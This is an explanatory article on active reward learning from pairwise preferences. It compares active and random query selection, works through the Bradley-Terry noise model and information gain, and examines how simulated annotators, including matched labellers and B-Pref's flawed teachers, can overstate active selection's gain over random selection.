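# Simulated and human annotators in tests of active reward learning

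## What is compared when active query selection is tested against random?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from that person's judgments, instead of from a goal a programmer wrote in advance. It produces a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number that is higher for behaviour the person would prefer. A robot or a language model can then train on those numbers through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that get more reward. The approach suits tasks where people can recognise good work but can't easily define it in code.

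The judgments are mostly comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two short video clips or two passages of text. Comparisons are easy to make, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) points out that a single answer carries at most one bit of information. A learner may need thousands of answers. Active reward learning tries to reduce that number through active query selection, in which the learner scores candidate pairs by how informative their answers are likely to be and shows the pair with the best score instead of a random one. The function that computes this score is called the acquisition function.

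The usual test runs active and random selection for the same number of questions and compares the resulting reward functions. The active gain is the active result minus the random result. In most published tests, a program answers the questions.

### From two clips to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran the whole reward-learning loop on simulated robots and Atari games, with three processes in parallel. An agent acted in its environment and trained on the current reward estimate. The system cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a paid contractor. The system also kept refitting the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers collected so far. The contractor could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair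 was left out of the data.

Fitting a reward model to such answers takes a formula that links rewards to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) is the total reward of clip A, summed over its time steps, and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the labeller picks the better clip. If two clips' rewards differ by 1 and β is 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so the labeller picks the better clip 73% of the time. With β at 3, this rises to 95%. At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the error rate falls to zero. A labeller who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational, and errs often when the two rewards are close but almost never when they are far apart.

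A gap of 3 at β = 1 also gives 95%, because only the product of β and the gap enters the formula. Doubling every reward and halving β therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so reporting that β was 1 means little without the scale of the rewards. Some papers fix that scale, as *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does by capping the length of the vector of reward weights at 1. Others leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

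The learner uses the formula to infer rewards from a person's choices. For each answer, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the clip the person chose. If it assigned 73% to one clip, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the sum of these penalties, called the cross-entropy loss. A Bayesian learner instead keeps many candidate reward functions and multiplies the weight of each by the probability it assigned to the observed answer. If one candidate assigned that answer 73% and another assigned it 27%, the answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2.7 in favor of the first. The remaining spread among the candidates is the learner's uncertainty, which active selection uses to choose queries.

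### How a learner scores its next question

A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs. Random selection gives each pair the same chance of being chosen, while an acquisition function ranks them. Most acquisition functions start with predictions for each pair from several reward models that all fit the answers so far. These models may be separately trained networks, called an ensemble, or samples from a Bayesian learner's posterior. Zhou and Biyik used five networks for their ensemble and a hundred samples for each of their other methods.

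Three scores recur in this literature, and all of them use the same predictions.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a predicted probability p, it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which peaks at one bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. An entropy-based learner averages the models' predictions for each pair and picks the pair whose average is closest to 0.5.

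Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions across the models, which measures how far apart the predictions are, regardless of their average. Christiano and colleagues used it to choose their questions.

Information gain is the expected reduction, in bits, of the learner's uncertainty about the reward from one answer. Its usual working form is

information gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

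*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains the two terms. The first is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the reward functions the person might have. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the learner can't predict the answer but the person would give it confidently. The paper's example of a bad question comes from a robot that is learning how fast to move and asks a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can answer that question, even though it splits the range of speeds in half.

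Three invented pairs show how the scores come apart.

| Predictions that A beats B | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model: 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half the models 73%, half 27% | 1 bit | 0.05 | 0.16 bits |
| Half the models 95%, half 5% | 1 bit | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |

Entropy doesn't distinguish these pairs, although the answer to the top one would teach the learner nothing. Disagreement and information gain rank these pairs in the same order, but they can rank others differently. Suppose half the models predict 75% and half predict 55% on one pair, while half predict 100% and half predict 80% on another. The variance is 0.01 for both pairs, but the information gain is 0.03 bits for the first and 0.11 bits for the second, because a person would answer the second more reliably. The predictions also depend on the β that the learner assumes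 in its choice formula. Raising it from 1 to 3, without changing the rewards, gives the pair in the middle row nearly the same predictions as the pair in the bottom row.

Volume removal is an older, popular alternative to information gain, but Bıyık and colleagues proved that it counts a question showing the same clip twice as optimal. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object to information gain because it uses questions to pin down every parameter of the reward, including those that hardly affect behaviour. Their replacement favours questions that bring the remaining plausible reward functions into agreement on whatever the designer cares about, such as how they rank a set of behaviours.

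"Active" selection can mean any of several methods, and the choice of method can determine whether there is any gain over random selection. Zhou and Biyik tested disagreement, entropy and information gain, each with five ways of representing uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their disagreement score made performance worse on some tasks.

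How well random selection performs depends partly on the pool of clips that researchers build. Random questions are usually poor when the pool holds mostly near-identical clips, so almost any selection score will beat them, but they are already decent when the clips vary widely. Random selection can also be hard to beat at the very start, before the learner has anything to base its scores on. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) cites benchmarks in which uniform random selection outperformed well-known active strategies when there were no initial labels and the budget was small.

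### Four kinds of simulated labeller

The terms "synthetic oracle", "simulated human" and "noisy oracle" describe annotators whose errors come from different sources. This difference matters a good deal for a method whose score depends on an assumption about errors.

A noiseless oracle always prefers the option with the higher true reward. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses an oracle that adds up the true reward over each clip and returns 1 if the second total exceeds the first, otherwise 0. It also uses a deliberately flawed labeller in the style of B-Pref, a benchmark of imperfect simulated teachers. The synthetic oracle of Christiano and colleagues was noiseless too, except that it reported a tie when both clips had earned the same reward. Their learner still assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice.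 The oracle made no such mistakes, so the learner gave its answers less weight than they deserved.

A matched labeller draws its answers from the same noise model, with the same β, that the learner assumes. In a recent experiment by Merker and colleagues, a simulated person teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup past a laptop and a human, or a kitchen utensil past a stove. The simulated person answers each comparison by the Bradley-Terry formula with a coefficient β₀, and the learner interprets the answers by the same formula and coefficient. The learner is thus given the labeller's noise model but not its rewards. The match applies to the comparisons, not to the ten demonstrations the simulated person gives beforehand. The researchers deliberately made it neglect certain features of the task in those demonstrations, so that the learner would start with a misleading picture.

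For a tuned labeller, researchers set β to reach a target error rate. Ellis and colleagues adjusted β until around 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. An error rate is easier to interpret than a value of β because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But it is an average over pairs, and it holds only for the kind of pairs used to calculate it. On one task in simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, simulated users gave an average of 2.8 wrong answers when information gain chose the questions and 6.0 when volume removal did, even though the noise formula was the same. A labeller tuned to 95% agreement on one mix of pairs may be well above or below that on the pairs an active method selects.

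A trained model can also replace the human annotator. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3, a Google language model, read a written description of a task's goal and then choose one option from each pair. Other researchers train a reward model on stored human answers and use it to label new pairs. In both cases the noise in the labels comes from the model and isn't specified in advance, so researchers have to measure it to know what it looks like.

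Of these four, only the matched labeller has, by definition, the noise that the learner assumes, but the others can match too, depending on the learner they are paired with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran noiseless labels, and gave them to a learner that assumed no noise. It kept every set of reward weights consistent with all the answers so far and discarded the rest. Its acquisition function looked for pairs on which some of the remaining weights favoured A and others favoured B, and scored them by how widely the remaining weights differed. One contradictory answer could leave such a learner with no weights at all, but a noiseless oracle never gives one, so this pairing is as closely matched as the Boltzmann-rational kind. A tuned labeller also becomes a matched one if the researchers give the tuned β to the learner. Ellis and colleagues assume that the learner has a model of how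 the person responds and mention no second β for it, so their labeller may well have been matched too.

A Bradley-Terry labeller does not guarantee a match between the labels and the learner's assumptions either. Fayazbakhsh and colleagues trained a model to rank, for example, footballers by market price and countries by happiness, with labels generated by applying a Bradley-Terry formula to the known values. They used the ratio version, in which an item worth 6 beats an item worth 4 with probability 6/(6+4), or 60%. The exponential version given earlier would make it 88% at β = 1. (In their notation, β is the strength of an item, not the rationality coefficient.) The learner was a decision-tree classifier that reads the features of both items and outputs a probability. It had no reward function or rationality coefficient, so it made no assumption that could match how the labels were generated.

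### Why researchers simulate

The obvious reason to simulate annotators is the time people would need to answer the queries. Christiano and colleagues found that contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and their experiments with people used between thirty minutes and five hours of human time each. That is practical for one experiment, but a proper comparison of methods needs many more answers. Zhou and Biyik tested five methods, each in an active and a random version, on twelve tasks, with twelve repetitions and sixty questions per run. Their main experiment alone comes to 86,400 answers, which would take 72 to 120 hours without breaks at the contractors' pace.

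Speed matters more for active selection than for most research with human subjects. An active learner can't prepare its questions in advance, because each one depends on the previous answer. A human annotator therefore has to wait while the learner updates, a delay that isn't a problem for a simulated annotator. One of the methods in Zhou and Biyik's comparison needs more than a thousand computational steps after every answer.

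Simulation also makes a run repeatable. Researchers can use the same simulated labeller and random seed in the active and random arms, so that only the choice of questions differs. People can't repeat a run this exactly, because they get tired and improve with practice. Bıyık and colleagues had to shuffle the questions from their two competing methods into a single random sequence so that participants could not tell which method had produced each one.

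The last reason is probably the hardest to give up. Researchers write the simulated labeller's true reward function, so they can compare the learned reward with it. Bıyık and colleagues measured the angle between the learned and true reward weights. Merker and colleagues took the twenty behaviours that the learned reward ranked highest and looked up their true rewards. With a real person, researchers have no known reward function to compare against. They can ask whether the person likes the result, or test whether the learned reward predicts the person's further answers, but the person's inconsistency affects both measures.

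### The four cells

Two choices define any such test, how the learner selects its questions and who answers them. Each has two settings, which makes four cells: active selection with simulated labels, random selection with simulated labels, active selection with people, and random selection with people. The first two give the active gain in simulation and the last two give the active gain with people. What matters for anyone who wants to rely on the simulated figure is whether these two gains differ:

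(active − random, with simulated labels) − (active − random, with people)

If active selection's gain over random is the same with simulated and human annotators, the simulation estimated the gain well, even if people gave worse answers under both methods. If the gain is larger with simulated annotators, the simulation overstated the benefit of active selection.

A study that tests active and random selection with simulated labels, but only active selection with people, can't show whether active selection's gain over random selection holds with people. Suppose, using invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1, that active selection reaches 0.90 and random selection 0.80 with simulated labels, while active selection reaches 0.75 with people. Active selection scores 0.15 lower with people, but its gain there depends on how random selection would have scored with people, which the study didn't measure.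 If random selection had scored 0.65, the gain would be 0.10, the same as with simulated labels. If it had scored 0.75, there would be no gain, and if it had scored 0.80, random selection would have been the better choice.

When a test leaves out a condition, it is nearly always random selection with human annotators. That condition is the least attractive to fund because it uses participants' time on questions that the researchers expect to be poor.

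| Study | Active, simulated | Random, simulated | Active, people | Random, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ellis and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| Fayazbakhsh and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Merker and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Zhou and Biyik | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Merker and colleagues included random selection as one of ten methods in simulation, but their twelve human participants answered only comparisons chosen by information gain, 960 in total. The study compares two starting beliefs for an active learner, and its human evidence on that question is strong. The headline improvement from the simulations, up to 30.8%, also compares two active methods, so it does not measure the gain over random selection. The user study by Bıyık and colleagues compared two active methods as well, with each participant answering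 fifteen questions chosen by information gain and fifteen chosen by volume removal. Ellis and colleagues used information gain as their baseline and reported no random arm.

The four cells are comparable only if the learner, the acquisition function, the pool of clips, the number of labels and the measure of success all stay the same. A consistent measure is hard to get in experiments with people, because their true reward is unknown. Merker and colleagues supplied a reward by telling participants the four things the robot should do, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the laptop, and showing them three example movements that scored well. This cleanly measures how well people convey a goal they were given, which may be easier or harder than conveying their own. Zhou and Biyik scored their reward models by how well the models predicted held-out answers. None of their methods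 did well on this measure with labels from crowd workers, and the researchers attributed this to the annotators' differing preferences. Low scores in both human cells could occur whether the gain from active selection is large or small.

Sample size is also a problem. Researchers can repeat the simulated conditions until their statistical error is almost zero, so the precision of the comparison depends on the human conditions. Suppose the gain from active selection is half as large with human annotators as with simulated ones. The drop is then half the size of the simulated gain, and because statistical error falls only with the square root of the sample size, detecting it takes about four times as many participants as detecting a gain as large as the simulated one.

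## Why does a labeller that matches the learner's noise model favour active selection?

An active learner uses its noise model to predict how reliably the labeller will answer each question, and chooses questions based on those predictions. A matched labeller draws its answers from the same model, so a simulation can overstate the gain from active selection. This can happen even if the simulated labeller makes as many mistakes as a person would, because the gain also depends on which questions it gets wrong. Random selection relies less on the noise model, using it only to interpret the answers.

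### The score is a forecast

A learner has to estimate how useful a question will be before it receives the answer, and the estimate depends on the choice formula. Information gain also allows for the person's own uncertainty, which the learner hasn't observed and must estimate with the same formula. Bıyık and colleagues, who favour information gain, acknowledge that the accuracy of their model of the person limits the method.

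MacKay (1992) raised the same problem in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early analysis of how to choose data by expected information. His criteria, like those in most work on active learning, assume that the model is correct, and he warned that this assumption might be a serious weakness for some models.

With a matched labeller, the learner's forecasts of information gain are correct by construction. Suppose researchers draw many simulated users' rewards from the learner's starting beliefs, and each user answers by the learner's formula. If the learner calculates an expected gain of 0.6 bits from a question, the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward will rise by 0.6 on average. The question with the highest forecast gain is therefore the most informative one to ask next. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that picking the best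 question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. But their proof measures information with the same choice formula, so it doesn't cover people who answer differently.

When people answer, the formula will overestimate the value of some questions and underestimate others, and picking the highest-scoring question favours the overestimated ones. Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 candidate questions in their simulations. With human annotators, a search that wide will probably find questions that score well only because people answer them less reliably than the formula predicts. Random selection asks such questions only as often as they occur in the pool.

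A wrong answer to one of these questions also misleads the learner more. The best-scoring questions are comparisons on which plausible reward functions confidently predict opposite winners, so any answer shifts the learner's beliefs a long way, whether or not it is correct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proved that the probability of a wrong answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also concentrates the learner's belief on fewer reward functions, so the learner becomes more confident as well as more mistaken. An active learner then uses those beliefs to choose its next question, whereas random selection does not depend on them.

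### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers. A learner is choosing between two hypotheses about a person's reward function. It gives each a probability of 50%, assumes β = 2.5, and can ask one of two questions.

On query A, the hypotheses predict opposite winners, each by a reward gap of 1. The choice formula gives the predicted winner a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2.5), or 92.4%. The average of the two predictions is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.39 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.61 bits.

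On query B, one hypothesis predicts a gap of 3 and the other a gap of 0, which gives probabilities of 99.9% and 50%. Their average is 75%, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.01 bits and 1 bit, or 0.50 on average. The expected gain from B is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits, so the learner selects query A.

Now suppose a person answers B exactly as the formula predicts but picks the right option on A only 62% of the time. Perhaps A is a choice between a quick, clumsy movement and a slow, careful one, and the person finds the trade-off hard. The formula would predict 62% for a gap of 0.2, so on this question the person behaves as if β were about 0.5. The answer to A is now worth 1 − H(0.62) = 0.04 bits, compared with 0.31 for B, so B now ranks above A.

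A learner gains even those 0.04 bits only if its noise model uses the 62% accuracy rate. This one still updates with β = 2.5. A correct answer therefore raises the probability of the true hypothesis from 50% to 92.4%, which adds 0.89 to its base-2 logarithm, while a wrong answer lowers the probability to 7.6%, which subtracts 2.72. The expected change in the logarithm is 0.62 × 0.89 − 0.38 × 2.72 = −0.48, so by this measure the query leaves the learner worse off than no query would.

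Adding random mistakes to the simulation at the same rate for every query doesn't test for this failure, which comes from people being unreliable on the particular questions that the learner prefers. If researchers return to the original model and flip one answer in ten on both queries, A is worth 0.36 bits and B 0.15, so A still ranks above B.

The table shows the active gain for a single question, with a noiseless oracle added. "Effect" means the expected change in the log₂ probability of the true hypothesis when the learner updates with β = 2.5. Under random selection, the learner asks A or B with equal probability.

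| How the labeller answers | Information in A | Information in B | Effect of asking A | Effect of asking B | Active gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the learner assumes | 0.61 | 0.31 | +0.61 | +0.31 | +0.15 |
| Never wrong, guesses on exact ties | 1.00 | 0.31 | +0.89 | +0.31 | +0.29 |
| 62% right on A, as assumed on B | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.48 | +0.31 | −0.40 |
| One answer in ten flipped on both | 0.36 | 0.15 | +0.31 | −0.15 | +0.23 |

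Uniform noise makes active selection look better here than the matched labeller did. A flipped answer does more harm on B, because that answer is almost impossible under one of the hypotheses. Researchers who ran only this test would conclude that active selection works well even when the labeller makes mistakes.

The noiseless oracle nearly doubles the gain from active selection. It doesn't match the learner's noise model, but the mismatch does no harm because the oracle is more reliable than that model predicts. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner uses. This matters for published results because Zhou and Biyik used a noiseless oracle in their main tests.

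With this learner, asking A beats asking B if the person gets A right more than 84% of the time, and asking A does harm if they get it right less than 75% of the time. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a kidney allocation study in which participants judged some pairs of patients repeatedly. On certain pairs, 10–18% of the answers differed from the person's usual choice, and the variation seemed to be larger on pairs that people found difficult. If the usual choice is the right one, accuracy on those pairs is 82–90%, so the ranking of A and B could go either way and an assumed accuracy of 62% is harsh. But consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, and people can be consistent in a way that the learner's formula doesn't capture.

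A more cautious learner, with β = 0.5, would have avoided this mistake, because it would have expected 0.04 bits from A and 0.08 from B, and asked B. Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β when a good estimate isn't available, although the learner then draws weaker conclusions from every answer, including the reliable ones.

They also tested the effect of β on selecting questions separately from its effect on interpreting answers. Their learner could ask a simulated person for a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop, and by default it assumed β = 1 for all three. The researchers supplied the correct values for selection, interpretation, both or neither. When the person was much more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1), using the correct values for selection mattered a great deal. When the default overestimated all three and demonstrations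 were the most reliable, the values used for interpretation had a significant effect. The experiment compared active learners only with one another, so it shows that a wrong β can misdirect question selection but doesn't measure the gain over random selection.

### Questions that cover too little

Active selection can also do worse than random selection when no answers are misleading, because it tends to leave parts of the pool unexplored. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with points on the curve y = x². A learner that fits curves of that shape can predict one end of the range from points at the other, but a learner that fits straight lines will match the points it has seen and miss badly elsewhere. Evenly spread points would at least give it the best straight-line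 fit over the whole range.

Simulated regressions confirmed this. When the learner's family of curves included the true one, adaptive selection needed fewer observations than random selection to reach the same accuracy. When the true curve was quadratic and the learner could fit only straight lines, adaptive selection ended up with worse predictions than random selection.

That result complicates the explanation given so far. The researchers had expected a wrong model to do harm by misdirecting the questions. But in this kind of regression the best next question doesn't depend on earlier answers, so the learner asks the same questions whatever the true curve is. Larger model errors still did more harm. The more likely cause is that a wrong model generalises poorly from any unrepresentative sample. Random selection avoids this because it draws questions from the same distribution as the cases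 the model will later predict.

Two studies outside preference learning found the same pattern. *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* (2023) selected 1,000 training examples from 201,000. Choosing the most uncertain examples worked well when the model was right, but did worse than random selection when the model was badly wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) tested a score that balances how informative an example is against how typical it is. In a badly misspecified regression, the score did worse than random when it weighted informativeness much more heavily than typicality, though it was competitive at other settings.

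### What else an oracle leaves out

A simulated labeller is easier to learn from than a person in ways besides noise. Ellis and colleagues set out the standard assumptions that the person prefers whichever behaviour has the higher total reward and that the learner knows how rewards turn into answers. They also assume that each answer depends on the reward and not on the other answers, and that some reward function the learner can represent predicts the answers about as well as the true one does. Researchers can build a simulated labeller that meets all these assumptions and never declines a question or gets tired.

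The true reward usually lies within the learner's model class because the same researchers write both. Sloman and colleagues tested a case where it doesn't. Their simulated people chose between a gamble and no change, and the learner assumed that they followed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its actual probability. When the simulated people did follow that theory, the learner learned faster with adaptive selection than with random selection. In other simulations they followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Across 1,000 of these simulations, each with 100 questions, the learner's predictions were systematically worse with adaptive selection than with random selection. The harm was smaller when the learner assumed noisier choices than the simulated people actually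 made.

Keswani and colleagues found a milder effect with simulated people who make moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Their learner assumed that each feature of a patient adds to or subtracts from a total score. The advantage of active selection shrank as the simulated people used more features that were hidden from the learner. When the simulated people followed if-then rules instead of adding up scores and there were few features, two active methods were about as accurate as random selection or less accurate. With many features, one of these methods had a marginal advantage after 30 comparisons.

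If the learner discards ties and refusals, as Christiano and colleagues did when contractors couldn't compare two clips, it has fewer labels to learn from. The loss is greatest for a method that favours near-identical pairs, as entropy-based selection can. Tests with an oracle that must choose don't show this loss, because the oracle returns a label every time. Bıyık and colleagues also ran simulations in which the labeller could answer "About Equal". On one task, this option reduced the average number of wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain from 2.8 to 1.1, and labellers used it 6.3 times on average. Learning also improved, but the learner had a correct formula for when labellers call a tie. When the researchers withheld the threshold at which differences become noticeable, performance dropped but was still better than with forced choices.

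Fatigue could increase or reduce the gain from active selection. An active learner's later questions have to separate reward functions that all fit the earlier answers, and these probably differ in finer ways. If people are tired by then, active selection may suffer more than random selection. But if active selection needs 30 questions where random selection needs 60, participants can stop before they get tired, and a simulation whose labeller never tires misses this benefit. Bıyık and colleagues account for the burden of answering by letting the learner subtract a penalty from each question's expected information and stop when no question is worth asking. This leaves the choice formula unchanged, however, so the simulated person's accuracy doesn't decline.

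Earlier questions can also change what a person prefers. Keswani and colleagues imitated this by changing the simulated person's preferences partway through a run of 50 comparisons. In one scenario, the simulated person went from weighing every feature to using only the most important one. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, the better active method overtook random selection within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods were no more accurate than random selection for the rest of the run, and sometimes less accurate. They were choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

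In that simulation, preferences changed at a fixed point, regardless of the questions. With real people, the questions may cause the change, and participants get different questions under active and random selection. The two groups could then finish with different preferences, and the active gain would no longer come from comparing two attempts to learn the same preferences.

### When the gain survives or grows

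Active selection may still keep its advantage with human annotators. Its gain shrinks when people's extra mistakes fall mainly on the questions it tends to select, stays the same when the mistakes affect both arms equally, and grows when they fall on the questions it avoids.

Keswani and colleagues found that the type of noise matters as well as the amount. When they added random error after the simulated person compared the two options, so that mistakes were most common on close pairs, the Bayesian active method stayed ahead of random selection even at high noise levels. When the person's priorities varied from one question to the next, the advantage disappeared at almost every noise level, although active selection did no worse than random.

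The gain from active selection can grow if the pool contains many pairs that people can't tell apart. Suppose the constructed example also has a query C, on which the hypotheses predict opposite winners by a gap of 0.2. The expected information gain from C is 0.04 bits, so the learner will never choose it over A. With a matched labeller, the active gain over a random choice among the three queries is 0.29. If people can't see such a small difference and guess instead, asking C lowers the log₂ probability of the true hypothesis by 0.04 on average. Only random selection ever picks C, so the active gain rises to 0.32.

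Information gain is designed to avoid questions like C, and in the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues it led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection did. But those simulated users followed the assumed formula, so the result can't show whether the formula identifies the questions that real people find hard. The formula doesn't have to identify them perfectly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in the model of the person can ruin the learned reward in contrived cases, but that under milder conditions the damage is at most proportional to the error. Their analysis covers learning from demonstrations that the learner didn't select, so it doesn't establish how much active selection would amplify the same error.

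## What happens to the gains when the simulated noise is wrong?

Researchers can program a simulated labeller to make errors that the learner's formula doesn't describe, which lets them test this mismatch without recruiting anyone. Most such experiments measure how much worse the learned reward becomes, not whether active selection still outperforms random selection.

### Six simulated teachers

For the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote one labelling program and obtained six simulated teachers by changing its settings. The program takes two clips and works through four steps:

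1. It adds up the true reward of each clip. If neither total reaches a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it answers that the clips are equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner from the Bradley-Terry formula with a chosen β. In this step the totals can give less weight to earlier moments in the clip.
4. It reverses the answer with a fixed probability.

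| Teacher | Setting | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, nothing else switched on | Always names the better clip |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | 10% of answers reversed | Errs equally often on close and easy pairs |
| Skip | Skip threshold above zero | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold above zero | Calls close pairs a tie |
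| Myopic | Discount of 0.9 per step | Judges a clip mostly by its ending |

Each teacher differs from Oracle in only one way, so researchers can see the effect of each flaw separately. The skip and tie thresholds are each a tenth of what the current agent earns, on average, over a stretch as long as the clip, so they rise as the agent improves. Myopic imitates a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

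The learners in B-Pref also use the Bradley-Terry formula, but without β, so Stoc comes closest to a matched labeller. Small differences in reward add up over a clip. If one 50-step clip earns 0.1 more per step than the other, Stoc picks the worse clip only 0.7% of the time.

Mistake gives the wrong label 10% of the time, however large the reward gap. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses both teachers, notes that no reward function can explain such labels. For example, with β = 1, a 90% chance that A beats B means a reward gap of 2.2. If B also beats C 90% of the time, the gap between A and C must be 4.4, so A should beat C 98.8% of the time, but with Mistake it does so only 90% of the time.

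### Active and random selection with B-Pref's teachers

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. On the walking tasks they divided each agent's true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, and on the arm tasks they counted successes. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The results with Stoc show that a teacher can be hard to learn from even when its errors fit the learner's formula. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal produced better agents than Oracle did.

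All the learners in that comparison used disagreement to select their questions, so the results show how much an active learner loses when labels are wrong, but not whether random selection would have lost as much.

The researchers also tried to make a learner account for mistakes. They softened the labels from Mistake, so that a clear preference counted as 95% instead of 100%, and trained an agent on Walker, the other walking task, with 500 answers. The improvement was marginal. The softened labels allowed for a 5% error rate, half the true rate, so they corrected only part of the mismatch.

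A separate experiment on Quadruped did include random selection. It used PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms, with ten runs per condition and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers. The active methods drew a batch of random pairs and kept the ones that scored best. Two scored pairs by uncertainty, one using ensemble disagreement and the other entropy. A third used coverage, which favours pairs that differ from one another in the robot's behaviour, regardless of the reward model's predictions. Two hybrids filtered pairs by uncertainty and then by coverage.

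Disagreement and entropy did better than all the other methods, including random selection. Coverage alone did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

The uncertainty-based methods also produced more ties. With the Equal teacher and 2,000 answers, they received fewer clear preferences than the other methods but still produced better agents. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain questions are very informative for the reward model. B-Pref also keeps ties in the training data, where they push the predicted rewards of the two clips closer together. The result might not hold for a person who refuses to judge close pairs. The Skip teacher doesn't settle this, because it keeps close pairs of good clips.

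Lee and colleagues chart the results for individual teachers but don't describe in the text how the lead over random selection changed from one teacher to another. Their results support the claim that, on one task and with one algorithm, uncertainty-based selection can beat random selection when teachers are imperfect. They conclude that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

The experiment was also a fairly easy test of active selection. The learner selected questions in ten rounds of 100 or 200 and updated its reward model between rounds, so an error in the model had few chances to affect later selections. B-Pref also leaves out information gain, which depends more on the noise formula than disagreement and entropy do.

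Some later work has nevertheless dropped random selection because of the Quadruped result. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) selected queries by disagreement in every experiment, on the grounds that disagreement had reliably produced the best policies among the methods Lee and colleagues discussed. The paper also uses B-Pref's flawed teachers, but without a comparison with random selection, its results can't measure the gain from active selection. Its Skip teacher also differs from B-Pref's in that it discards 10% of pairs at random.

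### What a wrong model of the person costs

Other researchers have studied reward inference with wrong models of people. Their learners mostly infer rewards from demonstrations and don't select questions, so the results don't directly measure the gain from active learning. They do show which wrong assumptions about people lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational behaviour by changing one part of the standard calculation of a best plan. An optimist, for example, overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic person undervalues distant ones. The learner watched these simulated people in 20 small random decision problems and tried to identify their reward function from 64 candidates. When the learner knew the exact form of the irrationality, seven of the eight kinds could, at the right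 strength, be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

In a driving simulation, the learner had to tell four possible reward functions apart by watching a driver. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so watching that driver supplied less than 1% of the information needed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver supplied about half the information needed.

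The benefit depends on the learner having the right model. When Chan and colleagues made the learner assume Boltzmann noise with β = 10 instead, this harmed its inference far more than the biases themselves had changed it. The learner could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. In one example, a myopic person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger, more distant one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

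In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

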